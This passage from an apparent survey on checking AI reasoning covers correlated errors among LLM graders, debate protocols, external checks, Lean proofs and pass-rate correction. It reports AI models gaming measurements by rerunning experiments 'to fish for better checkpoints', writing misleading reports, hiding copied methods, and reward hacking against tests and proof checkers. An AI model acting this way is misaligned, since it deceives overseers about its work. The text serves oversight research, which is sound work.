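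where the expected agreement is that of two unrelated models with the same accuracies. Without this correction, any two good models would look alike, since two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions. Nine graders marked free-text answers from 39 models without a reference answer. The more similar a model was to the grader, the higher its marks, and this held for all nine graders after controlling for the model's accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). One Qwen grader judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

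Two studies from 2026 apply the effective-number formula to panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority vote of nine independent models with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

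Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels that had to pick the better of two responses. These are their results on 400 pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one grader | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
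| All of these and three Gemini models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest models, from three different companies, count as barely more than one independent grader, yet they have the best majority vote. The effective number of graders measures independence relative to the panel's own members, so a high number doesn't make a panel of weak graders better than one strong grader.

Wrong reference labels could also explain some of the correlation, because good graders are all marked wrong on the same mislabeled items. If 5% of the labels in this test were wrong, three graders whose real mistakes were independent could still show a correlation of 0.56 at 92% accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found that corrupting up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among weaker graders, but those graders make many more real mistakes, which would hide the effect. On a second dataset,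 about the safety of responses, the three strong models matched the labels 71% of the time and had a correlation of 0.60. Wrong labels could explain all of that correlation only if about a quarter of the labels were wrong. The models therefore probably do share some real mistakes, but the correlation between those mistakes may be lower than the headline figures. The same doubt applies to the finding that more accurate models share more errors.

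It is less clear why the models' errors are correlated. Hossain and colleagues trained three open models with the same reinforcement-learning method and found that the models' errors became slightly less correlated, which is evidence against that kind of training being the main cause. Kohli found that asking the nine models to reason before answering raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46, which suggests that models can share a line of reasoning as well as a conclusion.

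### Different models, different information, different tasks

Using models from different families helps less than one might hope. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a real drop in correlation may not achieve much. If two graders accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

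p₁p₂ + r × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two graders each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they jointly accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving each grader's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read the verdicts of paired open models. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, joint acceptance was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

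Their study also suggests a way to find some shared errors without knowing the answers. For example, researchers can ask two models whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share an error, because the two answers contradict each other. But if both say that 61 is larger and not smaller, their shared error looks like agreement on the truth. In the models' text answers, contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors.

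Mixing strong and weak models lowers the correlation between their errors much more. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the errors of a strong model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07. This low correlation can be useful in training, even if the weak models make a simple vote less accurate. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones and found that the stronger model improved more when the two had made different mistakes before training.

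A grader with different information can catch errors that a different model with the same information can't. A grader from a tenth company still reads "13 March", while a second copy of the first grader can reject the chain if it has seen the postmark. The copy may share every bias of the original, but its verdict now depends on a fact that the chain's author didn't control.

Graders can also have different tasks. One might solve the problem without seeing the chain, while another looks only for reasons to reject the chain. But the tasks have to differ substantially. Hossain and colleagues asked some graders to choose between two responses and others to rate each response before choosing. Graders given different formats shared as many errors as those given the same one. Debate changes the task much more than a change of format does.

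### Why an opponent can help

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as an AI safety method in 2018. Two models argue for different answers, or one defends an answer that the other attacks, and a person or a weaker model decides which model is right. In training, the winner gets the reward. A panel member can simply agree with reasoning that reads smoothly, but a critic has to look for its weakest point to win.

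This should work well against a planted false step. Mittal and Arike's graders were better at recognising such a step on its own than at finding it in a whole chain, and a critic that points to the step leaves them only the easier task. Debate can also greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. Suppose two models disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 lines. They compare their values halfway through. If the values match, the dispute must be about the second half, and if not, about the first. They then repeat the comparison on that half, and after ten comparisons the judge has a single line to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that, in theory, a judge can decide correctly after reading very little of a debate's transcript.

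Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example from programming in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model writes a large code change. Its opponent says that one function returns the wrong value, then narrows the complaint to a single library call, and finally to the version of that library on the company's servers. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

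The judge in that example can look something up. If neither the judge nor the critic can see the parcel's postmark, the critic can only look for conflicts within the chain, and there are none. Debate then rewards the most coherent account, as the methods that optimise coherence do.

### Flaws that nobody can find

A critic can also fail when the judge has everything needed to check each step. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported on experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the error. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

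Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number known not to be prime, although nobody has found its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it has none at all. At least one of the two claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a flaw means little. The physics arguments were more troubling. To build one, the debater repeatedly picks a plausible claim that would be true if their favoured answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. After enough of these claims, the debater is either defending the truth or has several false premises that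 imply the wrong answer.

Honest arguments can also be long and fragile, so a judge can't distrust an argument just because it is long. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks 100 steps at random will find nothing wrong 90% of the time. A sound argument always passes this check, so passing favors soundness by a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Whether or not the argument is sound, one debater says it is fine and the other says it must contain a mistake somewhere.

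Barnes and Christiano had already countered several simpler tricks. For example, to stop a debater from changing the meaning of a vague statement, they let the opponent question a saved copy of that debater that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. This forces the debater to settle the details in advance, but it doesn't help when neither side knows where the mistake is.

### Prover–estimator debate

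Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules, under which the critic no longer has to find the flaw:

1. One model, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into a few subclaims.
2. The other model, the estimator, says how probable the subclaims are, separately and in combination.
3. The prover picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn.
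4. This continues until a person can judge the remaining claim directly. The prover gains the size of the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses that amount if it named the wrong one.

The prover also gets smaller rewards along the way for predicting how the estimator's probabilities in one round will conflict with those in the next.

Suppose the prover offers four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 75% probability of being true but gives zero probability to all four being true, so it rejects the conclusion. If the prover says that 75% is too low for one of the subclaims, it gains 0.25 when that subclaim is true, which happens three times in four, and loses 0.75 when it is false. The average gain is 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0. Under the older rules, the critic lost if it couldn't find the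 flaw, but here the prover gains nothing on average unless it knows more about the subclaims than the estimator does.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can expect a positive reward whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator, needing only moderately more computation, that keeps the prover's average reward close to what its share of correct answers would earn. The original proof of the first result contained an error, which a July 2026 revision corrects by changing a definition.

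The results assume that an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that the person who judges the last one is right. They also assume that the argument is *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with a probability of at most ρε, where ρ is fairly small. Suppose the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be flawed to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. But if a conclusion needs all of ten steps to be true, a 1% chance of error in each can add up to a 10% chance of error in the conclusion, so ρ is 10. Many reasoning chains, including the one about the parcel, need every step to be true.

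Stability affects only how useful the method is. If every argument for a true answer is unstable, the judge will reject that answer but still won't accept a false one. That is a sensible way to fail, though it may mean rejecting a lot of good mathematics.

Practical difficulties remain. Part of the estimator's computation grows as 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step, so it is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten. The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is only 1/ρ^(d+1) when the argument has d levels. With ρ at 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, while the reward in the last round alone can be as large as 1 in either direction. The theorems don't show that training would pick up such a small advantage amid so much noise.

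### Does debate make judges more accurate?

Experiments on simpler forms of debate have had mixed results. The early successes mostly came from tests in which the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, so part of the gain came from debaters telling the judge what the passage said.

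That study gave the judge the whole problem, in programming and abstract puzzles, and compared debate with letting the first model argue for its answer unopposed. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, where it cut the judge's false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to treat its objections as one more opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first statement had no measurable benefit.

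Debate may help human judges more than AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about little-known developments in science and technology. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while hearing from a single advocate had no clear effect. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly improve the group's accuracy under any voting rule. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had earlier found better results for models on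 claims about COVID-19. After a debate, AI judges imitating particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

Debaters can also win by rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length or an early framing meant to shape how judges saw the rest of the debate. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

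Unlike these four studies, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) trained the debaters to win. A model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, and its reward came from the verdicts of a weaker model acting as judge. When the solver trained alone, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. When it trained with a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, but the solver sustained it. This matters because, without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training.

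The solver and the critic in this experiment were the same model with different instructions, so the benefit came from giving the model a different task and didn't require a second model with different blind spots. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, including those where the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by penalising critiques above a limit of 50 to 150 words, but the limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake.

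## Outside evidence that can separate true chains from false ones

More graders and a determined critic still couldn't decide the late parcel's refund, because none of them can see the postmark. Someone has to go and look at it. This is an external check, meaning it provides evidence that depends on the facts and not only on what the chain's author wrote.

To define this exactly, let T be the text of the chain, H the claim in doubt and R a passing result. The check is external for H if

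P(R | H, T) > P(R | not-H, T)

Both probabilities take T as given because the grader has already read the chain and shouldn't count it twice. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a pass. The probabilities of passing and failing add up to 1, so if a pass is more likely when H is true, a failure is more likely when H is false. If passing an external check supports a claim, failing it therefore counts against the claim, though the two effects may differ greatly in size.

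A check provides outside evidence only for particular claims. The postmark is evidence of when the parcel arrived, but not of whether the refund limit is 12 days.

### The postmark, the second reading and the citation

As before, suppose the model reads postmarks correctly 90% of the time, so its chain leaves the odds on 13 March at 9 to 1. A clerk then looks at the parcel. Clerks read postmarks correctly 99% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine dates and are independent of the model's. The clerk will report 13 March with probability 0.99 if the parcel came that day, and with probability 0.01/9 if it came on another. The first probability is 891 times the second, so a report of 13 March would raise the odds on that date to about 8,000 to 1. In fact the clerk reports 17 March, which raises the probability of 17 March from about 1% to 91%.

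These figures apply only if the postmark is legible. If a smudge makes the 7 look like a 3 to everyone, the clerk will report 13 March whether the correct date is the 13th or the 17th. We would then need a different record, such as the courier's log, to find out which is right.

Suppose instead that the grader reads the same five lines a second time. Its new verdict depends only on T and perhaps on chance, so the verdict is equally probable whether or not H is true, and the ratio is exactly 1. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) connects this limit to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing a message cannot add information about its source, however capable the grader. Knowledge the grader gained elsewhere can serve as an external check, but the grader already has it at the first reading, so a second reading adds little.

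The chain's author might also follow the arrival date with a citation, such as "courier's log, entry 4471". The citation is part of T, so it can't be an external check on the chain, and the author could have typed it without opening the log. Reading the log entry does provide an external check, because the courier made the entry before anyone asked for a refund.

Even then, the author chose which source to cite. Suppose 20 documents discuss a claim, and each independently supports it 90% of the time if it is true and 5% of the time if it is false. Support from a document picked at random has a likelihood ratio of 18. But an author who searches all 20 will find at least one supporting document 64% of the time when the claim is false, and almost always when it is true. This reduces the likelihood ratio of a supporting citation to about 1.6, so a grader should also look at sources the author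 didn't cite.

The table compares six common kinds of check.

| Check | Fact it responds to | What it leaves unchecked | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Whether the answer matches one that somebody worked out separately | The steps | The reference is wrong or incomplete |
| Tests on code | What the program does with the chosen inputs | All other inputs | The tests are too few, or the author can see them |
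| Cited source | What the source contains | Whether the source is right | The author picks a convenient source, or the grader misreads it |
| Proof checker | Whether a formal conclusion follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement means what people intended | Extra axioms, or a flaw in the checker |
| Measured outcome | What happened | Why it happened | Luck, or selective reporting |
| Qualified examiner | Whatever the examiner knows or can find out | Anything the examiner takes for granted | Experts disagree or share a mistake |

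### Reference answers

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reference answer helps a grader. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test and corrected their reference answers. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers.

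Five of the models then acted as graders. In one task, they had to pick the right answer over a wrong one. The table shows their agreement with the experts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It separates questions the grader had itself answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

| Grader | Grader's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
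| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Giving a grader its own answer as a reference is much like giving it a second reading. It helped on questions the grader could already answer correctly, but had no effect or did slight harm on the rest. An expert's reference made the biggest difference on those remaining questions. The graders date from 2024. Newer models could answer more of the questions unaided, but they would presumably have the same trouble with any they still got wrong. The experts also had the same references when they marked the finance answers, which may have raised their agreement with graders given those references.

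A model can write the reference, but the reference has to be right. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five graders' agreement with the experts averaged 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which people had verified, and 0.69 with the experts' own. It fell to 0.21 with references that someone had edited to contain a mistake. This is a practical problem because 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references that came with the existing test were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

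The graders in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) also followed a deliberately false reference solution, and sometimes gave correct student answers almost no marks. They still ranked the answers fairly well, so the false solution distorted the marks more than the ranking.

References can also be right but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that grading 624 open-ended factual answers against references produced 5 wrong passes and 66 wrong failures. Most of the wrong failures were acceptable answers that the references didn't list. A match was therefore much more trustworthy than a mismatch.

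The problem is worse for tasks with many good answers. Kumar and colleagues had a grader check summaries against news articles. Access to the article raised the grader's precision, the share of its complaints that point to a real error, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. A summary can differ from the reference in many ways without being wrong, so references are better for grading arithmetic than for grading summaries.

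### Opening the source and running the program

In another example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they gave no way to determine the cost. A grader that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate attempts. When the grader also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

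On a larger collection of claims, Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's accuracy on sound items and on defective ones. Three graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive grader cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it scored lower without the source than the cheapest did with it. In one test, a grader given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text.

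Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company called Hosho, wrote down their predictions before running the experiments. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds they had set, so their measurements deserve more weight than the theory behind them. A grader with the source still makes mistakes, such as counting a claim as supported when the document doesn't address it, as happened with the court decisions described earlier. Even a perfect comparison would only show that a claim matches its source. If the courier typed 13 March in the log by mistake, a claim with that date would match the log and still be false.

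Tests on code check behaviour directly. Suppose a model writes a refund program and explains it step by step. The program should grant a refund only when delivery takes more than 12 days, but it also grants one at exactly 12 days. Tests with deliveries of 5, 14 and 30 days pass, but a test with 12 days fails. Passing tests are good evidence about the cases they cover and weaker evidence about others. Even a correct program will refuse the late parcel's refund if someone mistakenly enters 13 March as the arrival date.

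A program can also give better feedback than a grader that lacks the relevant facts. In another of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a model revised texts that had to meet explicit requirements, and a program counted how many they met. The first drafts met 84%. After feedback from a grader that hadn't seen the instructions, the revised texts met only 70%. Feedback did nearly as much damage in a less extreme condition, where the grader saw the user's request but not the requirements. Simply telling the model to revise brought the figure to 87%, and giving it an accurate list of the failed requirements brought it to 90%.

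### What a proof checker found in a 15,000-page proof

Proof checkers are the strictest of these checks. In Lean, which most recent work uses, people or models write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, so smooth prose can't influence the outcome.

The largest test so far concerns the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Finite simple groups are the pieces that make up all finite groups. The original proof that the list is complete fills about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean version of 43.1 million lines. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 24 days under the direction of the company's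 staff.

According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), most of the problems the formalization exposed in the published arguments were minor, such as typos, errors in tables and missing hypotheses. But 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy, and the most serious involved a key component called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the 1986 proof depends on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and so is the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

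For forty years, a true theorem had a published proof that didn't establish it. Checking only whether the theorem was true would have passed that proof. Finding the fault required a step-by-step check, which worked because Lean doesn't accept an assertion just because it is plausible or comes from a respected author.

### What a checked proof proves

The parcel chain would also pass a proof checker such as Lean, because its last line follows from the earlier ones. Lean would verify that if the parcel left on 3 March and arrived on 13 March, no refund is due. That is true, but the customer's parcel arrived on 17 March.

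In mathematics, the gap is usually between the formal statement and what people take it to mean. A missing condition or a slightly unusual definition can lead to a valid proof of the wrong theorem. In *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2*, Testa (2026) reports that definitions and statements written by AI are more prone to such mistakes than human ones, and that people tend to spot them quickly. Somebody therefore has to read the final statement and every definition it depends on, but they don't need to read the proof to know that the statement is true.

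This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c and any whole exponent n of at least 3. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare Anthropic's Lean proof with the papers it followed. The final statement is the intended one, but some intermediate results are narrower than the published versions or use different definitions. None of the differences Asher investigated was a mathematical error.

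A correct formal proof may also differ from the written argument it is supposed to check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show this with the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof, which relied on factorising the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on both factors being nonnegative. At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof that Lean accepted, although the written argument was wrong.

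Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the written paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using the first m + 4 derivatives of its input. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs m + 5. The Lean proof uses a series whose terms shrink like 1/k⁴ instead of the written proof's 1/k³, which requires the extra derivative. The theorem itself is proved, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written lemma is false. But anyone who wants to reuse that lemma can't rely on the Lean code to verify it.

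Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their claim covers all possible texts, so people can still compare a particular lemma with its formal version, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

Proof checkers can have flaws too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bogus proof that exploited a flaw in Lean. A command that lists the axioms behind a proof showed an extra one, which amounts to trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the real proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and has no unproved placeholders. Trail of Bits recommends further work on independent kernels, so that a flaw in one program needn't determine whether a proof is accepted.

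### Measuring what the write-up reports

A model that does research may also write the report on it, and the report can be coherent whatever the experiments showed. Epoch AI, a research group, tested this by asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training technique, with 3,000 hours of processor time each. It judged the results against SDPO, a recent human method that neither model had seen.

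Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it also slowed training, and the figure was 15% after adjusting for time. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both write-ups implied success. They described the techniques' mechanisms in detail, though those mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier methods they drew on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue but left out the facts that mattered. A grader looking for contradictions would have found few.

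Both models also manipulated the measurements by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

A measured outcome is a much better check if the author can't choose which measurement to report. If random variation in a technique's scores follows a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if the technique does nothing. A new run doesn't have this advantage if its score is reported regardless of the result.

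### Asking someone qualified

Some work has no reference answer or test, so people with the right training have to judge it. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Experienced members of the chamber assessed the models' answers, and an AI grader's marks differed substantially from the members' assessments.

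Examiners can also notice shortcomings that standard tests don't cover. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models in the title, which lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

The best examiner of an argument may be someone whose work it uses. After OpenAI released a proof that "non-sofic" groups exist, settling a long-standing question, colleagues wrote to the mathematician Andreas Thom for an opinion. Thom (2026) recounts in *On the existence of non-sofic groups* that a crucial step relied on earlier work by Thom and Gábor Kun, and that within days Thom had explained the main ideas publicly. But few people could do that for any given proof, and training a model can require a great many verdicts.

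Experts also disagree. All three markers in Krumdick and colleagues' study gave the same clear verdict on only 54% of the answers. On another 14% they reached no consensus or agreed only that they weren't sure. The researchers left those answers out, so the graders were scored only on the clearer cases. Experts can also share a blind spot for a long time, as the 1986 proof shows.

### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

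Checking the answer is often a poor way to check the chain of reasoning behind it. Suppose the model misreads the parcel's postmark as 19 March instead of 17 March. It calculates a delivery time of 16 days and grants the refund, which is the right decision. Of the nine wrong dates it could read, three (16, 18 and 19 March) lead to a refund. The right decision is therefore only three times as probable after a correct reading as after a misreading, a likelihood ratio of 3, compared with 891 for the clerk's confirmation of a date.

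If sound chains always reach the right answer and unsound ones reach it with probability u, a right answer has a likelihood ratio of 1/u in favour of the chain being sound. On a yes-or-no question, an unsound chain will be right about half the time by luck, so the ratio is about 2. Lucky guesses are rarer when a question has many possible answers, but a model can still make a mistake that doesn't affect the result, or recall the answer and write unsound steps towards it.

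A false step matters even when the decision is right, because people reuse reasoning. A model that reads 17 March as 19 March will grant an undue refund on a parcel posted on 6 March, because it will count 13 days instead of 11. Anyone who approved its method because the first decision was right would not expect this error.

An action can succeed even when the explanation behind it is wrong, as with the compiler-tuning models described earlier. It can also fail when the explanation is right. When models chose settings for training another model, a task in which they could observe more of what determined the result, Chacón Sartori found that their explanations were right 30 percentage points more often than their actions succeeded.

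In Epoch AI's test, GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score. It built its technique from a partial copy of SDPO but didn't mention this in its account. The score was real, but it wasn't evidence that the model had invented anything.

### When the check becomes the reward

Rewarding an external check can weaken it as evidence, just as rewarding coherence can. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 600 are correct. All 600 pass the tests, but so do 40 of the 400 wrong ones, so 94% of the passing programs are correct. Training then rewards passing the same tests, and the model learns to get 300 of the 360 failing programs through by making them recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs. After training, 940 programs pass but 64% of those are correct, and the likelihood ratio of a pass has dropped from 10 to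 about 1.2.

Each kind of check has a shortcut like this. If the grader confirms only that a cited page exists, a model can cite a real but irrelevant page. If it compares only the final answer, the steps can be filler. In the polynomial example, Bastounis and colleagues asked for a particular argument in a form that Lean would accept, and a model could pass Lean's check with a different argument. Testa warns of cruder methods, in which a model uses Lean's programming features to bypass the kernel or tampers with the files it produces.

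The usual defence is to keep some checks out of the reward. A developer can hold back some of the tests, repeat an experiment from the beginning, or read sources the author didn't choose. Training doesn't directly reward the model for passing these checks, so passing them is better evidence that the work is correct. It becomes weaker evidence if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the work passes these checks too.

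### Questions with no early check

For some claims, the decisive evidence arrives too late. Suppose a model forecasts that a courier's late deliveries will double between 2026 and 2050. Its chain has three steps: late deliveries have grown by 3% a year, they will keep growing at that rate, and 1.03²⁴ is about 2. The courier's records can confirm the past growth and a calculator can confirm the arithmetic, but the doubtful step is the continued growth, which nobody can check for decades.

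Partial checks still help, mostly by ruling chains out. Suppose the grader is 80% sure of the growth figure and 50% sure that the trend will continue, and treats the two as independent. It should then give the chain a 40% chance of being right on both points. Confirming the growth figure raises this to 50%, and further work on the records cannot raise it higher. But if the records show that late deliveries have been falling, the chain fails.

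One can also test the method on the past, for instance by using data up to 2002 to predict 2026. This is less convincing with a language model, because its training data may cover what happened after 2002, just as the training data of the newer models in Epoch AI's test probably covered SDPO. New forecasts about next month avoid this problem, but each one provides little evidence. If an event that a model considered 70% likely happens, the likelihood ratio is only 1.4 in favour of the model's 70% forecasts coming true 70% of the time rather than half the time. Skill at predicting next month also may not carry over to 2050. The consistency tests described earlier apply to forecasts too, but they can only show that some of a model's probabilities must be wrong, not that any are right.

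Some answers can never be checked decisively. Nobody can observe whether a customer who left would have stayed if the company had paid the refund, though the company could compare similar customers who did and didn't get refunds. Legal interpretations are also hard to check, because no measurement settles what a rule requires. A grader can confirm that the cited cases exist and contain what the chain attributes to them. Beyond that, the closest thing to a check is the judgement of qualified people, and where they disagree, there may be no better answer to compare the chain with.

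## How many checked cases a grader needs

External checks are often too slow or expensive to run on every answer. A company with 10,000 refund claims can have an AI grader read every chain of reasoning, but it may be able to afford to check only a few hundred postmarks. Those checked cases show how often the grader is wrong, which makes its other grades more useful. The number of checks the company needs depends on how good the grader is, how the company picks the cases, and whether the model has changed since the checks.

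### Correcting a pass rate

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of right answers it passes. Its *specificity* is the share of wrong answers it rejects, or 1 minus its false acceptance rate. If the true rate is the share of all answers that are right, then

pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts the right answers that pass and the second counts the wrong ones. Solving for the true rate gives

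true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI graders.

Suppose the grader passes 80% of the refund decisions, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%. The true rate is then 0.30 / 0.45, or 67%, so the pass rate overstates the model's accuracy by 13 percentage points. If more than 91% of the decisions were right, the pass rate would instead be too low, because the grader would reject more right decisions than it passed wrong ones.

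The bottom of the fraction is the grader's pass rate for right answers minus its pass rate for wrong ones. If the difference is small, slight errors in the measured rates make the corrected figure very uncertain. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had graders read reasoning chains for multiple-choice questions with the final answer removed. On law questions, the grader Mistral Large passed 72% of the chains written by the small model Gemma 3 12B, though only 33% of that model's answers were right. On the checked cases, the grader passed 86% of the chains that led to right answers and 72% of those that led to wrong ones. Even with about 370 checked cases, the corrected figure could have been anywhere from 0 to 38%.

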